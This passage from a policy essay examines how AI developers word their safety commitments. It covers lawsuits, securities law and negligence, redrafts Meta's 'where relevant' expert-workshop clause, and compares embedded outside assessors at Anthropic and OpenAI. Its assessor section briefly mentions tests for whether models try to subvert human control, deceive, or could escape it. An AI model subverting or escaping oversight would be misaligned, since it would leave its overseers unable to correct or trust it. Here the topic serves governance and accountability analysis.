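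Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money or property because of the conduct. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an advocacy group can count the resources it spends responding to a threat to its mission as such a loss. In November 2026, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the defendants' own warnings about catastrophe, which the groups present as evidence that the companies knew the danger and carried on.

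### Promises that mislead investors

Investors can sue when a company's false statement costs them money, but courts dismiss claims based on puffery, which means statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "We are committed to safety" would probably count as puffery.

Hewlett-Packard benefited from this rule in 2017. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's code of conduct, and its shares fell. Shareholders sued, arguing that the published code had misled them about how the company's leaders behaved. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim, reasoning that a code of conduct expresses aspirations and does not promise that everyone will comply. An AI company could make the same argument about a framework full of "aims" and "intentions". The argument would be weaker if the law required the company to follow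 its framework.

Safety statements can be specific enough to sue over. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record. The claims included accident rates, which can be checked, and the shareholders said these were false. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

Even the word "may" can mislead investors. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept referring investors to earlier warnings that such problems could occur, without mentioning that one had. In 2021 the same appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit over this to proceed, because a warning about a possible event can suggest that it hasn't happened yet. Facebook challenged a similar ruling in the Supreme Court, which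 dismissed the appeal in 2024 without deciding the question.

Wording a statement as the company's own opinion also gives only limited legal protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer could therefore be liable if it tells investors "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without disclosing that it never tested them.

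These rules became more relevant to AI safety when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In an amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, which Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The warning helps protect Anthropic from investors who later claim they weren't told. But if insurers had already refused such cover when Anthropic described this as a possibility, the warning would have the same fault that shareholders found in Alphabet's.

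A registration statement carries more risk for a company than a blog post. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and the statute that protects many corporate forecasts does not cover those made in an initial public offering. Other opponents can also use the same candid warning, as the advocacy groups have.

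Securities law protects investors' money, though, so investors can recover nothing for a broken safety promise that never affects the share price. Under SB 53, by contrast, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage.

### Published practice as evidence of carelessness

In a negligence case, a company's own rules can help show that it was careless. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's rules on emergency driving as evidence of what due care required, but not as conclusive proof.

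*Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002) shows why courts don't treat a company's own rules as the legal standard of care. A customer slipped on a puddle at a store in Indiana, and the trial judge told the jury that it could treat the company's employee manual as showing what Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The court said that a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and that making its rules the legal standard would discourage it from setting strict ones.

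SB 53 holds a developer to its own rules even where they exceed ordinary care, which the Indiana court refused to do. The court worried about discouraging ambitious rules, and critics might have the same worry about SB 53. A legislature could still reasonably accept that risk, because outsiders have little except the framework by which to judge an AI developer, whereas a shop's customers can compare its floors with those of other shops.

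Negligence law also limits what a company gains by loosening its wording. Suppose a company promises four weeks of testing in its framework but does only two, and its model then helps someone cause an injury that further testing would have prevented. The victim could show the jury the promise, and the company could answer that two weeks was reasonable. If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, the victim would lose useful evidence but could still sue.

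### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned much older promises. Musk helped to found the organisation as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it millions of dollars. He later argued that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission by building a business on top of the nonprofit. OpenAI denied this. The trial began in a federal court in Oakland on 27 April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

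OpenAI hedged one of its founding promises. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the nonprofit, stated that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" makes this a promise of effort. "When applicable" adds a condition but doesn't specify what has to apply or who decides. It could mean whenever openness would benefit the public, or whenever the directors thought it would. If a model could help people build weapons, either reading would let OpenAI keep it closed. Protecting sales would be a much weaker reason under the first reading, because the sentence gives public benefit as the purpose.

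The founders' emails support a loose interpretation. Musk replied "Yup" when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to him and others in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science.

The certificate also stated, without any such qualifier, that the technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation was not organised for anyone's private gain. These statements gave Musk a better basis for complaint than the one about open source, although "benefit the public" is also vague. OpenAI could argue that hundreds of millions of people benefit from a product that only a well-funded business could have built.

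Musk's claims failed in May 2026 because he had brought them too late, so the trial did not settle any of this. ArcaMax reports that a jury threw out the suit. Musk first sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

Hedged wording makes such deadlines harder to manage. If OpenAI had promised to publish the code of every model within a year, Musk would have known the date of the first breach. A promise to "seek" openness "when applicable" has no obvious date of breach. A plaintiff who sues early may have too little evidence that the organisation has stopped trying, but may miss the deadline by waiting for clearer evidence.

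California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has the clearest authority to enforce a charity's purposes, declined to join Musk's suit and refused to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). His office negotiated separately with OpenAI over its restructuring plan. In October 2025 he announced that his office had "secured concessions" to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). "Prioritized" is hardly more precise than "when applicable", but OpenAI made these concessions to an official who can take it to court.

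## How can a hedged commitment be written so that outsiders can check it?

A company needs some flexibility when it makes promises about models it hasn't built yet, but it doesn't have to be the only judge of whether it kept those promises. A drafter can test a clause by asking how an outsider would find out that the company had broken it. "As far as practicable, we will have outsiders test every model before release" does badly on this test, because only the company knows what was practicable. The table shows eight ways to improve the clause, with invented figures.

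| Device | Example | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the qualifier | "Testing is practicable if a qualified firm can start within 30 days" | The company can't stretch the word later | The definition may fit badly in a case nobody foresaw |
| Outside comparator | "Tests will last at least as long as the average at three named rivals" | Lax habits inside the company are no excuse | The standard falls if the rivals' standards fall, and their records may be secret |
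| Deadline | "We will contact testers 60 days before release" | The company can't create its own excuse by starting late | A fixed date can cause pointless delay |
| Published reasons | "If we skip a test, we will publish the reason before release" | Silence becomes a breach | Staff spend time on it, and the reasons may be empty |
| Named decision-maker | "Only the head of safety may approve an exception" | Outsiders know whom to question | That person may take the blame for a decision others forced |
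| Reversed burden of proof | "We will treat a test as practicable unless we can show otherwise" | The party with the evidence has to produce it | The company must keep more records, and someone must judge them |
| Change log | "We will publish old and new wording, with reasons, before a change takes effect" | The company can't quietly delete a promise | Useful corrections take longer |
| Floor | "Every model will get at least five days of outside testing" | A minimum survives however anyone reads the qualifier | The minimum may become the norm |

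Deadlines, floors, change logs and published reasons are the most useful devices when nobody outside a company has the power to rule on whether it kept a commitment, because any reader can notice, for example, that a reason never appeared. A reversed burden of proof is less useful in that situation. It works in British safety law because an employer has to convince a court, but a company that put one in its own framework would decide for itself whether it had met the burden.

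The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how specific a definition can be. Its imaginary developer runs a light check on a model at set points during development, such as each doubling of effective computing power, so a sixteenfold increase would require at least four checks. The developer also fully reassesses its most capable models on the market every six months, with three exceptions. One applies when the developer will release a more capable model within a month, which an outsider can check by waiting a month. Precise wording doesn't make a framework adequate, though, and METR warns that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

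### What "comply or explain" has achieved

Since the 1990s, British company law has required companies listed in London to follow a code of good governance or publish their reasons for not doing so. Under the current code, for example, a chair should not stay more than nine years after joining the board. A company can keep its chair for a tenth year if it gives shareholders a reason.

*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations with very little information for investors. The European Commission's 2011 green paper on corporate governance reported that companies across the EU gave insufficient explanations in more than 60% of cases.

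The flexibility still seems to have been worthwhile. *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (Arcot and Bruno, 2007) found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed the others, including those that complied. Well-run companies may write better explanations, so the result doesn't prove that departing from the code helped them. But it suggests that a rule without exceptions would have forced some good companies to change arrangements that suited them.

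Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, responded to weak explanations by setting out what a good one contains. The company should give the background, a clear rationale and any steps it is taking to reduce the added risk. If the departure is temporary, it should say when it expects to comply. "The board values the chair's experience" would fail, since a company could say that about almost any chair in any year. If the company instead wrote "The chair will stay until June to complete a merger", shareholders could check in June whether that had happened.

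An AI developer could easily copy this list, but most people who read its explanations can't vote against the directors, as shareholders can when they dislike an explanation. A drafter should therefore rely less on reasons alone and add a fixed minimum requirement where the danger is greatest.

### Redrafting "where relevant"

Meta's framework contains a good clause to practise on. Meta holds exercises to work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and it says that as part of these it will "host workshops with experts, including external subject matter experts where relevant". The phrase appears in both the earlier version 1.1 and the 2026 revision.

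Some flexibility is reasonable, because outsiders may add little to a workshop about a minor update, and Meta notes that for some risks it must work with government officials, who have knowledge that others lack. But the clause doesn't specify who decides whether outsiders are relevant, and it doesn't require a record of the decision. If Meta broke the clause by leaving out a relevant expert, people outside the company would probably never know.

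Meta already has a suitable decision-maker. Its framework makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out risk assessments, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. The first redraft uses this person and a duty to give reasons:

> We will include at least one outside expert in every workshop, unless the Director of Alignment and Risk concludes that no outside expert could add relevant knowledge. The Director will record the reasons before the workshop, and we will publish them before we release the model.

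The other redraft adds a floor for dangerous models:

> Within three working days of deciding that a model needs a workshop, we will invite at least three outside experts in the relevant field. If we have rated the model "high" risk or above, at least two must take part before we release it to the public. Until then, we may offer it only to customers whose identity and purpose we have checked. We will publish the dates of the invitations and the workshop, and each expert may publish a short statement on whether they had enough time and information. For other models, the Director may hold a workshop without outside experts after recording and publishing the reasons.

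Both versions would also need to define "outside expert", perhaps as someone Meta has not employed or paid in the past two years, apart from a standard fee for workshops.

#### A release under pressure

Suppose Meta plans to release a model on 1 March, the same week as a rival. On 15 February, tests unexpectedly show that the model can work out why a virology experiment failed, and Meta rates it "high" risk. Five of Meta's own biologists can hold a workshop on 20 February. Two outside virologists agree to take part but are free only on 8 March, which would delay the public release until 10 March.

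| | Meta's wording | Redraft with reasons | Redraft with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Meta release the model to everyone on 1 March? | Yes, if it decides that outsiders aren't relevant | Only if the Director concludes that no outsider could add anything | No |
| What could outsiders check? | Nothing that this clause requires Meta to publish | The reason, and who gave it | The dates, the number of experts and what they thought of the process |
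| What does keeping the promise cost? | Possibly nothing | A nine-day delay, unless the Director has an honest reason for an exception | A nine-day delay for the public, but not for vetted customers |

Under the current wording, a manager at Meta can sincerely decide that five biologists are enough, especially with a launch approaching. The redraft with reasons makes this harder because it doesn't accept virologists being busy as a reason. The Director would have to write that no virologist outside Meta knew anything useful, shortly after the model had surprised Meta's own staff. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might also make the Director more careful. Even so, a determined company could publish a weak reason on the morning of the launch, and the model would already be public by the time critics responded.

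The floor prevents this, but its details matter. A stricter-sounding rule that Meta must invite experts thirty days before a workshop would have delayed the workshop until 17 March, although both virologists were free on the 8th. Counting from the day Meta discovers the need avoids that delay. The limit on early customers also needs care. Meta's framework allows "controlled deployments" to a small percentage of users, but 1% of 100 million users is a million strangers, any of whom could misuse advice on virology.

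Neither redraft requires Meta to follow the virologists' advice, and Meta could still pick experts it expects to agree with it. The experts' right to publish a statement helps a little, but readers would still have to trust that Meta had shown the experts all the relevant test results, unless someone with access to its records could confirm it.

### Could embedded assessors do the judging?

Since autumn 2026, two companies have let outside assessors work inside their offices. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer do this and committed Anthropic to it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage saying that part of the assessors' job would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same month. The resulting arrangements differ considerably.

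| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company manages them | Its risk assessments, with no company veto | Redaction of some sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Two reports, including the limits on its work | Redaction of confidential information, and use of what employees say |
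| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Its own findings | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | A report under its own editorial control | Redactions, approval of staff, and a ban on results about internal-only models |

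Anthropic's terms are the broadest. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company can't veto what they publish. By contrast, for a review that METR began under earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part. It did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but readers had to trust the company not to use those powers.

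OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

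#### Compliance or risk?

As described, none of the four projects at OpenAI would check whether the company follows its safety frameworks. Apollo Research will test claims about how training affects a model, such as the plan's example "training did not incentivize subversion" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce comes closest, because it will read internal evaluations and safety documents, but it will assess whether the tests are good, not whether OpenAI ran every test it promised.

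In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. An outsider had thus applied the company's wording to the facts and published the result. Compliance and risk need separate assessments, because a company can cross its own threshold while the danger is still small, or stay within a badly chosen one while the danger grows.

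Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Better drafting can't solve that scientific problem, but it can produce promises about conduct that are easy to verify, such as a promise to invite three virologists by a certain date. An ordinary auditor with access to the right emails could check that in an afternoon, so METR's scarce experts wouldn't need to.

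Meta might find this kind of access reasonable. It was one of four companies that gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Showing an auditor workshop records would reveal far less.

#### What redaction does to a finding

Some redactions are legitimate, and the better agreements let assessors describe the effect of those redactions. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request one simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused. These terms resemble "comply or explain", except that the assessor writes the explanation, which makes boilerplate less likely.

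Two of OpenAI's restrictions would matter more if the assessors were checking promises. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. If an employee said that a manager had cancelled a promised test, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive Transluce's full findings, but outsiders couldn't use them to check a promise about those models.

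Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it makes little sense for a finding that the company skipped a workshop, because publishing that helps no attacker. An agreement could allow delay for security holes and require prompt publication of findings that wouldn't help attackers.

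### Would companies promise less?

A lawyer at Meta who read the redraft with a floor might advise replacing the clause with a sentence about valuing outside advice, which California's law would apparently allow. If companies respond to every improvement in wording by removing the commitment, critics who demand firm language will end up with frameworks that contain fewer commitments.

The loss would be smaller than it looks, since outsiders couldn't check the original clause anyway. But staff who want to invite a virologist can cite the "where relevant" clause in an internal argument, and they couldn't if Meta deleted it. A drafter can reduce the problem by separating a modest minimum from a more ambitious goal. Meta might refuse to promise five outside experts at every workshop but agree to promise two for its most dangerous models and state five as an aim.

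Comparison between companies also puts some pressure on them to make specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company makes a specific commitment, its rivals find it harder to call that commitment impractical. This pressure is probably strongest for procedural promises that take little effort, like keeping a change log, and weakest for promises that could delay a profitable release.

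Legislators could go further and require a developer to keep a record for the regulator whenever it relies on a phrase such as "where relevant" to skip a step in its framework. The record would state who made the decision and why. Adding more hedges would then create more paperwork for the developer and more evidence for the regulator. A company could still avoid the duty by removing the step from its framework, so the law would also have to specify which subjects need a real procedure.

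### Assessors who need the company

An assessor that depends on a company may read that company's promises generously. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI laboratories. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

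Money is a smaller concern with METR, which is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. Goodfire looks less independent. Mowshowitz compares its work to a contractor's and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

An assessor funded by donations still depends on the company for access. Transluce hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce gets to see. An assessor in that position might soften a criticism without being asked. METR's finding about Anthropic's threshold is some evidence that an assessor can work closely with a company and still disagree with it publicly. But METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which made the disagreement easier for both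 of them.

The agreement between a company and its assessor is also a promise, and the same devices can strengthen it. It could run for a fixed two years, allow the company to end it early only for a breach of security or confidentiality, and require the company to publish its reasons for ending it within a week. The assessor could then publish a harsh finding early in the term without losing access. It might still worry about renewal unless someone other than the company, such as a regulator, chose the next assessor.
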